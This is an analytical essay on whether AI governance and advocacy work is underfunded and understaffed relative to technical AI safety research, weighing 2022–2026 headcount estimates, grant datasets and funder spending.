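# Policy work and technical research in AI safety: how unequal the attention is, and why

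## What the complaint says and what the terms mean

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Technical AI safety is research on the systems themselves. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its makers or users intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), robustness (getting a system to behave properly under strange or hostile conditions) and evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or conduct). AI governance covers all work on the laws, institutions, standards and norms that shape how people build and use AI. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) includes the policies of AI companies as well as those of governments, so a company's rule about when to publish risky research counts as governance, just as a statute does.

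People in AI safety have complained for years that policy work and practical work get too little money, talent and attention compared with technical research. The complaint combines at least three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

### Kinds of governance work

If cars keep hitting pedestrians on a street, designing better brakes is technical work. Studying whether lower speed limits save lives is governance research. Writing the by-law, including the limit, the fine and the office that collects it, is drafting. Persuading councillors to vote for it is advocacy. Buying the cameras, hiring the staff and keeping the scheme running is practical building.

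The same jobs exist in AI. A governance researcher might ask whether governments should monitor the development of large models. A drafter turns the answer into a policy proposal: a bill, rule, treaty, standard, contract or detailed plan that sets out who does what, with what powers and what budget. An advocate takes the proposal to decision-makers or the public. A builder sets up the laboratory that tests the models, or the service that collects reports of accidents. US tax law defines lobbying on specific legislation and treats it differently from other advocacy. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) non-profit, which may lobby only a little, but not gifts to a 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely.

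Clarke, writing about governance work motivated by AI's very long-run effects, orders these activities from foundational to applied. Strategy research sets high-level goals, and tactics research looks for plans to reach them. Policy development turns a plan into a precise request in language a policymaker can use. Advocacy involves working out who should make the request, to whom and when, and civil servants or companies handle implementation. Clarke considers the applied work important because one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. In 2022, Clarke advised that policy work should mostly build capacity that helps with a broad class of problems, because nobody knew how AI would develop. Clarke also supported pushing for narrowly targeted measures that were obviously good, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but warned that a harmful early policy could constrain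 later ones. One reader replied that probably no idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation.

These categories sometimes overlap. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is technical work by the definition above, but a regulator may be the person who most wants the result. Practical building also doesn't fall entirely under governance. For example, a company that sells tools for catching misbehaving models is doing practical building by technical means.

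### How technical work got its head start

AI safety began as something close to philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than people at any mental task. From 2005 the organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on the dangers of AGI instead. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these concerns to a wider public. According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, both groups concentrated on the technical problem of making an AGI's goals match human values, although only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research.

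AI safety began to attract money and machine-learning researchers in 2015. Elon Musk donated to the new Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers that Campos and Schiff credit with bringing the subject into mainstream academia. The foundation Open Philanthropy started a programme on AI risk at about the same time. Governance institutes followed a few years later. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started in 2018 inside Bostrom's institute, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology started in 2019 at Georgetown University in Washington, with money from Open Philanthropy.

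OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians wanted advice. In 2023 Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could warn about the technology, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Campos and Schiff write that the movement, until then mostly technical, shifted much of its focus to policy, and that the few experts suddenly faced more requests from every side. MIRI later turned from research to public outreach.

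### Why a few funders matter so much

Much of the early money, and many of the people, came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. For most of this history, governments funded little of the research that companies didn't want to pay for, so jobs appeared mostly in areas where foundations opened programmes. Career advisers in the movement then told graduates about those jobs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists career advice, web forums and prize competitions among the channels through which the community formed and passed on its ideas.

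Open Philanthropy became the sector's main grantmaking body. Campos and Schiff describe how it expressed its own strategic preferences through grants that trained young researchers, paid for fellowships and conferences, and started new organisations. A grantmaker, meaning the person who finds, judges and recommends grants, can therefore influence what a young lawyer or programmer does for a living. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It still names Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, as its largest funding partner, and it considers total spending on AI safety too low.

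These funders also have a particular way of choosing. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, who studied EA as a form of philanthropy, found that ranking and measurement are a large part of how its members justify where the money goes. The best-known instrument is the importance, tractability and neglectedness test. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, developed it around 2013, according to the EA Forum's page *ITN framework*, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a formal version in late 2014. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* puts the informal version as questions: how much better the world would be if people solved the problem, how solvable it is, and how few resources it already has. In the formal version the factors multiply and the middle units cancel:

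good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose two towns have equally severe outbreaks of the same disease, but one has a single nurse and the other has fifty. Another nurse doubles the effort in the first town and raises it by 2 per cent in the second. If the same percentage increase in effort solves the same share of the outbreak in both towns, the new nurse does fifty times as much good in the first. But if the first town has no medicine, she may do no good there. Tractability is the term for how much of a problem a given percentage increase in effort solves.

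The test is about marginal value, the good that one more person or dollar would do, not the average good done so far, so an imbalance between two kinds of work proves little by itself. Technical research might get more resources because its problems are larger, or because the next researcher would still achieve more than the next lobbyist. The comparison also depends on what people count. 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, explained in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* that it would count only resources that people spend intending to solve a problem, because tracing accidental help had proved impractical. That rule leaves out a company's work to make its chatbot more reliable in order to sell it, even though such work may well improve safety.

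### Three complaints

The broadest complaint is that governance as a whole gets less attention than technical work. A law PhD student with a first degree in AI made it in 2022, in *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding*. The student had researched faulty AI in criminal evidence and found that companies already knew how to fix the faults, which looked easy to fix, but didn't because an unsafe product was quicker and cheaper to sell. The student argued that even a perfect solution to alignment could go unused unless somebody makes people adopt it, and that this work has to start decades early because law changes in such small steps. The student also reported that grantmakers seldom took non-technical projects seriously and rarely gave reasons for a rejection, but wondered whether the applicants had just been unlucky. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*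 makes the same complaint about LessWrong, a forum where much of the field talks. It argues that governance could give technical researchers more time, and that well-aligned AI would still leave the danger of a permanent dictatorship or of people slowly losing their influence.

Jason Green-Lowe's complaint is about the balance of work within AI governance. He ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, and in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) he argues that drafting and advocacy lag behind governance research. Governance research here means studies of policy questions that do not themselves produce a text someone could adopt. Green-Lowe grants that a new field needed some of this research, but thinks it is largely finished. He says that people have to promote policy ideas and get them enacted, and that too much research has left "orphaned policies", his term for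 published ideas that nobody has drafted in full or taken to decision-makers.

The head of the French think tank CeSIA restated the case in mid-2026, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He argues that the field gives status to research and little to the work of changing officials' minds. He also argues that funders treat a second group with the same message as redundant, even though officials come to believe a message by hearing it from several independent people. He and Green-Lowe disagree about what is missing. Green-Lowe wants somebody to write the bills, while the CeSIA head thinks there are plenty of good ideas but too few persuaded officials. Advocacy could therefore be short of people while drafting is not, or the reverse. Both men lead organisations that do the work they want funded, and the CeSIA head tells readers to discount his essay for that reason.

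Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, makes the clearest version of the complaint that practical building gets less attention than research of every kind. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) he writes that status, pay and access to advisers go to researchers, so talented people who might have started organisations become researchers instead. He blames the field's academic origins, podcasts and career guides that favour researchers, and grantmakers who have at times deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He suspects that temperament also plays a part, because the sceptical, cautious people who tend to worry about AI seldom launch companies. Kidd admits that his evidence is thin and that he has an obvious conflict of interest.

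A long reply under his post disputes most of this. The commenter's main examples of founders from AI safety are the people who started OpenAI and Anthropic, a discouraging precedent for someone who thinks those companies increase the danger. The commenter wants more organisations, but expects that young people pushed to found one would often end up selling training material to the big AI companies. Kidd's essay also differs from the complaint as people usually put it, because many of the founders he praises set up research groups or programmes that train researchers. His argument only partly supports practical building in the stricter sense, which means setting up and running organisations, services, tools or public capacity that put a safety measure into use.

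These complaints call for different remedies, some of which conflict. A foundation that moves a grant from a governance researcher to an advocate eases Green-Lowe's worry but doesn't change the balance between governance and technical work. If it pays for ten new policy scholars instead, governance catches up a little with technical research, but advocacy falls further behind research.

The opposite view, that policy is no longer neglected, appears mostly in replies and histories. In 2022 one reader pointed out to the law student that Open Philanthropy already had a specialist in AI governance and had made large grants there, and that other funds employed people trained in law, economics and philosophy. The student conceded that the real shortage might be of talent. More money would do little to help if nobody suitable applied. Campos and Schiff's account of the turn to policy after ChatGPT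 partly supports the view that policy is no longer neglected, though they do not claim that the gap closed. Another commenter raised a separate doubt about tractability, suggesting that governments might mainly need to stay out of the way, but allowed that even this would take policy people to arrange.

### Which evidence can answer what

People go wrong when they use one kind of evidence to answer a question that needs another kind. For example, they might treat a headcount as proof that the next hire should be a lobbyist.

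| Evidence | The question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Headcounts, usually in full-time equivalents (two half-time staff make one) | How many people do each kind of work? |
| Grant records | Where does the money go? |
| The text of published proposals | How many are specific enough for someone to adopt? |
| Funders' own accounts | What reasons do funders give for their choices? |
| The law on charities | How much political work may a non-profit pay for? |
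| Surveys and career programmes | What do people in the field want to do, and what do they train for? |
| Histories of three policy organisations | What helped or stopped particular groups in practice? |
| Arguments from theory | Where would one more person or dollar do most good? |

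## Counting the people

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on AI safety, so any headcount relies on staff pages and guesswork. The most detailed public attempts come from Stephen McAleese, who lists organisations, estimates how many people at each one work on safety, and adds them up. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) put the field at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, in full-time equivalents. He counted only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. His "non-technical" category covered research on governance and policy, plus work about the field itself, such as his own post.

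In his tables, McAleese estimated that there were 277 technical and 86 non-technical people, a ratio of 3.2 to one. He was far from sure of either figure. His 95 per cent ranges overlap, at 99 to 558 for technical staff and 41 to 203 for non-technical staff, and he said he had put less work into the second estimate. One reader went through the non-technical list and argued for a total of about 55, mainly because McAleese had credited broad institutes with safety researchers they didn't have. McAleese replied that the reader's estimate seemed better than his own, and cut several entries. With 55 non-technical people, the ratio would be about five to one. By either estimate, the broadest complaint, that governance as a whole gets less attention than technical work, was fair in 2022.

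### The count of 2025

Three years later the gap looked much smaller. The revised version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) reported 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The first version, from September 2025, had 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones.

He found the organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then visited each group's website himself and estimated its staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. He described the final number as an intuitive guess. For a company such as Google DeepMind, he worked from its published safety research and counted only teams that do such work full time. For a non-technical institute with wider interests, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

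Between the two posts, the count of governance staff rose almost sixfold in three years, while the count of technical staff doubled. A good part of the governance increase was real growth, though not all of it. Of the 489 people, 195 work at organisations that started in 2023 or later, including the European Union's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The twelve groups that appear in both non-technical tables grew from 76 people to 166, and GovAI alone grew from 10 to 40.

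But another 128 people work at organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, that existed in 2022 by McAleese's own dates and were missing from his non-technical table that year. The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge also rose from 4 people to 25, probably more because of a change in who was counted than because of hiring. The technical list grew longer too, but its 2022 version already had a catch-all row of 80 people, compared with 10 in the non-technical table. So either the first post undercounted governance or the second counts it more broadly, and the shift from a three-to-one ratio to near parity overstates how much changed.

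Google Scholar provides a count of researchers that doesn't depend on anyone's list of organisations. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers there who gave AI governance as one of their fields, and in 2025 he found more than 300. That is a large increase, though some of it may come from researchers adopting a fashionable label without changing what they work on.

### Why the growth rates mislead

McAleese also fitted curves to the numbers from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage every year, fitted the technical side best, with organisations growing by 24 per cent a year and staff by 21 per cent. A straight line fitted the non-technical side well, although growth picked up around 2023.

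People sometimes quote a growth rate of 30 per cent for non-technical work. The first version of the post didn't give this figure, but the revised version says that the linear models describe growth of approximately 30 per cent a year in both organisations and staff. Linear growth has no constant percentage rate, though. A field that adds 30 people every year grows by 30 per cent when it has 100 people and by 6 per cent when it has 500. The 30 per cent can only be some kind of average, so comparing it with the 21 per cent doesn't show that governance is catching up. One LessWrong reader concluded from the same analysis that governance was growing more slowly than technical work.

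A deeper problem with the curves is that McAleese entered each organisation at its 2025 size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. When someone who remembered the field in 2015 objected that the total of about 50 for that year was too high, McAleese agreed. The curves therefore show when today's organisations started, weighted by their current size, and reveal little about when they hired. His 2022 post instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from zero, and found growth of 28 per cent a year for technical researchers. Because the two estimates rest on different assumptions, the drop from 28 to 21 per cent is not evidence of a slowdown.

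### Recounting the table

McAleese published his tables, so anyone can check his totals. The original technical table listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader spotted the mistake, and the revised table has a single row with 30. This correction brings the total to 604 active staff, because the original rows added up to 624, four more than the total he printed. On the non-technical side, the revised summary gives 500 people at 49 organisations, but the table beneath it still lists 489 people at 45 organisations, so 489 is the figure readers can check.

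Whether to count government staff is a harder choice. The non-technical table includes 50 people at the EU AI Office, 25 at AISI and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Without these three groups, the total falls to 404. But AISI also has 50 people in the technical table, and it would be odd to remove a government's policy staff and keep its scientists.

A member of the Leverhulme Centre wrote that its 25 people cover a wide range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of them do work relevant to the most advanced AI. He said much of that quarter mainly does technical testing and uses the results to advise on policy. He expected McAleese's count to be too high for places like the Ada Lovelace Institute as well. McAleese replied that he had guessed the fractions, might have guessed too high, and could lower the Leverhulme figure.

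| What goes into the count | Technical | Non-technical | Technical people per non-technical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, September 2025 | 620 | 489 | 1.27 |
| Apart Research listed once, with 30 people | 604 | 489 | 1.24 |
| Also without AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office on the non-technical side | 604 | 404 | 1.50 |
| Also without AISI's technical staff | 554 | 404 | 1.37 |
| Also with the Leverhulme Centre cut to a quarter | 554 | 385 | 1.44 |

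A count meant to show how neglected AI governance is should include the government rows, since officials who enforce the rules are working on the problem regardless of who pays them. But funders and career advisers don't decide how many officials Brussels hires, so the count should omit them when the question is whether funders and advisers steer people towards technical work. Even without the government rows, technical staff outnumber the rest by at most 50%.

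### People the list misses

The most basic objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, who wrote that the count measures people at AI safety organisations, while many academics do safety work without calling it that or belonging to such a group. He also noted that the table left out many Chinese groups and listed 10 people at CHAI, where he would have counted 18. He thought the missing people outnumbered the ones McAleese had counted wrongly. McAleese accepted that his total was only a proxy for the size of the field, and said he might add a category for people outside the listed organisations.

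These omissions could change the ratio a lot. To return to three to one without adding anybody in governance, the technical list would have to be missing about 860 people. That is conceivable if every university researcher who works on robustness counts. But a definition that loose would also include the social scientists and lawyers who write about regulating AI, and another reader pointed out that their literature is now enormous. Readers also named policy groups missing from the list, including Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. Nobody has counted both sides using the looser definition.

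The count of company staff is also weak. The Leverhulme commenter complained that McAleese had included Google DeepMind but left out other companies with safety or governance teams, and said he could see a case for including all of them or none. McAleese promised to add more companies to the non-technical list. The table now lists OpenAI and DeepMind on both sides, with 10 non-technical people each, but it lists Meta and Anthropic only on the technical side, with 40 researchers at Anthropic. It seems unlikely that Anthropic has nobody working on policy.

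A newer count suggests that the technical figures for companies may be low as well. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson contrasted safety staffing at the big AI companies with their spending on making their systems more powerful. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times McAleese's figure.

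Glass.ai used a much broader definition than McAleese did. It counted anyone who might help make AI safe to use, including security staff, people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Three of the companies still called the result too low but wouldn't supply a better figure, and Anthropic argued that safety is part of the job in all its main teams. The estimate doesn't separate technical staff from policy staff, so it can't give a new ratio directly. A rough upper limit comes from assuming that all 373 people are technical and substituting them for the 85 technical people McAleese has at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. This raises the technical total to 892, or 1.8 for each of the 489 people on the other side, which changes the ratio more than all the corrections in the table.

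Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. The available evidence suggests that technical work still has between a fifth and four-fifths more people than governance. The common view that the field has only a handful of policy people is out of date, so the first complaint holds only in a weak form.

### Researchers and advocates

McAleese's table shows a different balance within governance. He gives every non-technical organisation a category, and the nine he labels as advocacy have 79 of the 489 people. Pause AI (20) and The Future Society (18) account for almost half of those 79. There are between seven and eight technical people for every person at an advocacy organisation. The groups he labels as research have 161 people, or 201 with GovAI, which he labels "governance" although it is best known for research. With GovAI included, research groups have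 about two and a half people for each person at an advocacy organisation.

The labels are rough, since they apply to whole organisations. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts, appears under advocacy, while Encode AI, which campaigns for legislation, appears under governance. But the two organisations are about the same size, so swapping their labels would hardly change the result.

Jason Green-Lowe counted individuals instead. In 2025 he went through the websites of organisations in US AI governance, with some help from LinkedIn, and found 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates. The ratio is 3.6 to 1, and he was confident the true ratio by his method lay between 3 and 4. He uses it to argue that the field should move researchers into advocacy.

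He sorted people mostly by job title. A "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" went into the first group, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" into the second. He assigned managers according to what their staff did, or split them evenly if he couldn't tell, and divided support staff in proportion to each organisation's work. He left out government employees, most professors and students, everyone in technical alignment, and organisations that mainly recruit, raise money or run conferences. He counted people as American if their institution was based in the United States, unless their title indicated otherwise. He made a snap judgement from a short biography about whether someone worked on AI governance, and kept only people who seemed to favour some active form of it.

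Two of Green-Lowe's exclusions affect the ratio of researchers to advocates in opposite directions. He omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, because most of its research doesn't deal with how to govern the technology. Including them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4. He also omitted the ten people at his own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, because most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund it and he expected his staff to need other jobs soon. If all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio to 3.1. Green-Lowe calls the Epoch omission conservative, but omitting ten people from an advocacy workforce of about 66 isn't conservative, because it raises the ratio.

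To allow for researchers who also talk to politicians, Green-Lowe assumes that about 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, and that they achieve half as much per hour as professionals, who have more practice and better contacts. This takes the equivalent of 20 people off the research side and adds the equivalent of 10 to the advocacy side, leaving about 180 to 65, still close to 3 to 1. The conclusion holds even if these assumptions are wrong by a wide margin. For the two sides to be equal, researchers would have to spend 36 per cent of their time on advocacy if they were as good at it as the professionals, or 48 per cent if they were half as good.

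The weak point is that the public can't check the list. Green-Lowe didn't publish it because many policy organisations in Washington prefer not to be known for their interest in catastrophic risk. He considers that preference misguided, and notes that the information is all public and took him only a few hours to collect, but he didn't want a privacy dispute to distract from his argument. He offers to show the list to people who have a particular concern, if he trusts them. His own group needed money for advocacy, which is a good reason to distrust his borderline calls, such as whether to count a policy director as half an advocate. Still, it would take a great many borderline calls to turn 55.75 into 200, and McAleese, who was measuring something else, also found far fewer people in advocacy than in research.

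So the second complaint is better supported than the first, at least for advocacy. We can't tell from the counts whether fewer people also work on drafting than on research, because Green-Lowe uses only two categories, and a "policy analyst" who spends her days writing model bills counts as a researcher. Some of his 202.5 researchers may be doing the drafting he thinks is missing.

### Who counts as a builder?

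The third complaint, that practical building lags behind every kind of research, is the hardest to test because neither man counts it separately. McAleese's technical table mixes laboratories with firms that sell security tools, and it includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which train or house researchers. The non-technical side includes a five-person service for whistleblowers and a two-person group that works on technical standards.

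Government bodies account for the most practical building in his tables. AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office have 135 people between them, about an eighth of everyone he counted. Excluding them to show that governance is short of people also removes most of the evidence that anyone is building. The number of builders among the 135 is uncertain, since the 50 technical staff at AISI run evaluations, which are research as well as a public service. Green-Lowe's census can't resolve this, because he left out government employees and the organisations that recruit and train people, where many of the builders work.

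## Counting the money

Many funders publish lists of their grants, but the lists are incomplete and often put policy work and technical work under one heading. One of the few series that separate the two comes from a LessWrong user's dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, published in July 2026. According to this dataset, yearly funding for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The totals it lists in between are $1.5 million for 2020, $3.6 million for 2021 and $10.3 million for 2022. Technical safety got $24.6 million in 2023, so governance received 43 per cent of the combined total that year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that funders shun policy.

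### What the dataset leaves out

The author entered one fact per row of the table and tied each to a primary source, such as a fund's announcement, a tax filing or a government page. The author warns that the number of events listed for a year mostly reflects how hard anybody looked for them. The early years rest largely on retrospectives, while the author searched 2024 and 2025 in far more detail.

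An itemised grant is one sum to one recipient, while a donor's annual total covers everything it gave that year, including many of the same grants. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants come to $177 million and its annual totals to $304.5 million, but adding the two would count some of the money twice. The author keeps them separate, and does the same with venture capital and pledges. The FTX Future Fund, for example, pledged about $160 million at its launch but paid out only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before the crypto exchange behind it collapsed.

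The itemised money totals $763.6 million and comes from 79 entries. Some entries record a fund's giving for a whole year, so the coverage is better than that count suggests. *Announcing Trace* describes a much larger database, launched in August 2026 by the funding platform Manifund, with more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion. Even Trace may miss a lot, since 80,000 Hours guesses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that philanthropists had given the field somewhat under $5 billion by mid-2026. Trace also can't settle how the money divides between policy and technical work, because AI assigned most of its subject labels and Manifund warns that some may be wrong.

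The 2023 comparison also covers only part of that year's money. Stephen McAleese, who made the headcounts, estimated in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* that Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in AI safety grants in 2023. He estimated that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which then mainly gave away the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $30 million. Together, the two funders gave about $76 million, while the dataset's split covers $43 million. Nobody has sorted the rest into technical work and governance.

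### When one grant makes the year

The dataset's governance figures omit 2019, the year Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the policy centre at Georgetown. The grant is three times the governance total for 2023 and larger than the totals for all five listed years combined. Spread evenly, it would add $11 million a year from 2019 to 2023, enough to put governance ahead of technical safety in 2023, although multi-year technical grants would need to be spread the same way. The headline 46-fold rise in governance money from 2018 to 2023 depends on starting the comparison the year before the largest grant and then leaving that grant out.

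Technical totals have the same problem. Open Philanthropy's technical giving jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. Without it, the total would have been $13.2 million. The grant was for general support, so it's unclear how much safety research the money bought.

McAleese puts the median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety at about $257,000 and the mean at $1.67 million. The mean is so much higher because of a few very large grants, so the total for one year and one subject can depend on a single grant.

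### Papers and money

The dataset's author also compared grants with papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before journals publish it. For each subject, the author multiplied the grant money by the field's average number of papers per dollar to predict the number of papers, then divided the actual number by the prediction. If the average were one paper per $100,000, the prediction for a subject with $1 million in grants would be ten papers, and the subject would score 37 if it had 370.

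Interpretability scored about 37. The number of papers a year rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while the dataset has only $1.04 million in interpretability grants for the whole period. That sum is certainly too low, since McAleese lists a single Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6 million to the research group EleutherAI for interpretability in November 2023. Adding this grant alone would cut the score to about 11. Companies such as Anthropic also fund interpretability research from their own budgets, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors, which the author counts separately from grants.

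Governance, by contrast, received more money than its number of arXiv papers would suggest. But arXiv misses much policy work, which often appears as reports, briefings and law review articles, and advocates and drafters may publish no papers at all. Governance could therefore look overfunded either because donors were generous or because the money paid for things other than papers.

The mismatch is still evidence against the idea that funders neglected policy until it had a research literature, because much of the money arrived before the papers did. A ratio of dollars to papers can't show whether the money was enough.

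### The gap before 2025

Funding for policy lagged in the early years. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked mostly on broad strategy, and at MIRI, which did technical research. In 2016 total spending doubled to $6.6 million, but budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20 per cent. The article suggested that the training route into non-technical work was harder to specify and improve.

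The article also gives two reasons not to read too much into the gap. It left out work on near-term AI policy, so it missed some governance money. It also valued company researchers at about $300,000 a year, so a researcher who moved from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI could cost roughly ten times as much without doing ten times the work.

Estimates of the largest funder's 2024 spending on technical safety differ widely. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the figure as $46 million, while a 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's public database found $28 million in grants, about two thirds of it for evaluations. The lower count was about two fifths too low, or used a narrower definition. Taken alone, it would be a steep fall from the $81.7 million that the July 2026 dataset records for 2021, and might suggest that technical research had become the neglected side.

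### Coefficient Giving since 2025

The same letter reports that technical safety giving more than tripled to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a wider category that combines technical safety, security and field-building. In that category, commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

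Neither document gives a total for governance, and we can't get one by subtraction. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds up Coefficient's public grant lists and finds $324.3 million in 2025 from its main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI. Subtracting the $157 million for technical safety leaves $167 million, but that is neither an estimate of governance funding nor a reliable ceiling on it. Coefficient reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, which is more than the whole fund, so some of those grants must come from other funds or be missing from the public list.

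The large grants Coefficient has named in 2026 are mostly for technical research. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than its technical giving in all of 2025. It also gave more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

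A grant of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI is harder to classify. McAleese's overview lists Epoch with organisations that work on governance, but Jason Green-Lowe left it out of his census of AI governance. Moving this grant from one category to the other would change the difference between the two totals by $136 million.

Funding for technical research has grown very fast since 2024, and no public data show whether funding for governance has kept up. The two were nearly equal in 2023 but may no longer be.

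More new money is on offer for practical building than when Ryan Kidd complained about the treatment of founders. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, it offers between $200,000 and $2 million for the earliest stage and more than $200 million for the largest projects. These are offers, though, and some of the new organisations will do research.

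### The other funders

Coefficient no longer dominates as heavily as it did. The table gives Manifund's estimates for the larger funders as of November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI work it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Technical work, governance and field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Defences against biological and cyber threats, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
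| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Varied; it mostly advises wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems; governance is its only named AI programme |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100M | International cooperation, and safety and governance capacity in Asia and Europe |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Mixed |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Mainly academic research |

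Across all the funders that Manifund lists, including smaller ones, Coefficient's share would fall from about 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026. Some money appears twice, because funders give to each other. The forecasts are also uncertain. For Longview, the August edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled the growth in a running total on Longview's website, which implies about $350 million for 2026. By November the estimate was $200 million.

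Macroscopic and Astralis lean towards governance, and together they may give up to $200 million in 2026, more than ten times the governance money in the dataset for 2023. Macroscopic's half also has to cover animal welfare and other causes, but even a fraction of it would be large by the standards of a few years ago.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of SFF's $34.3 million went to AI, but doesn't divide that amount between technical work and policy. Tallinn's published priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI and off-switches, alongside technical projects such as controls built into hardware. In 2026 SFF divided its main round into tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness, which don't separate policy from technical work either.

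### Field-building and evaluations

Individual grants can be hard to label as policy work or technical research. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the record of a $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI, a safety non-profit. The grant pays for a bigger technical research team, a fellowship and a governance team, but the record doesn't include the amount for each. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* describes a separate $6.65 million grant for events and outreach that serve both safety research and governance.

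Money can also move between policy work and technical research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists CSET, which started with the largest governance grant of its time, among FAR.AI's backers.

Wider categories obscure the split between policy and technical work just as much. Under a single label, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a project on export controls for AI chips, $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, and improvements to FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems used to test models. Coefficient Giving's call for governance research accepts technical projects as well as legal analysis and policy reports. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Request for Proposals* describes the same call as covering "technical AI governance", meaning technical work that helps people make or enforce rules.

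The SFF analysis has a sensible method for handling recipients that do more than one kind of work, though it uses the method to separate AI from other causes. It calculates a minimum for each cause by counting only grants to organisations that clearly work on it, and a maximum by adding the full grant of every organisation that does some such work. Applied to FAR.AI's $28.7 million, this method would put the governance share anywhere between zero and the full amount. A few dozen grants like that would make any precise ratio of governance to technical funding meaningless.

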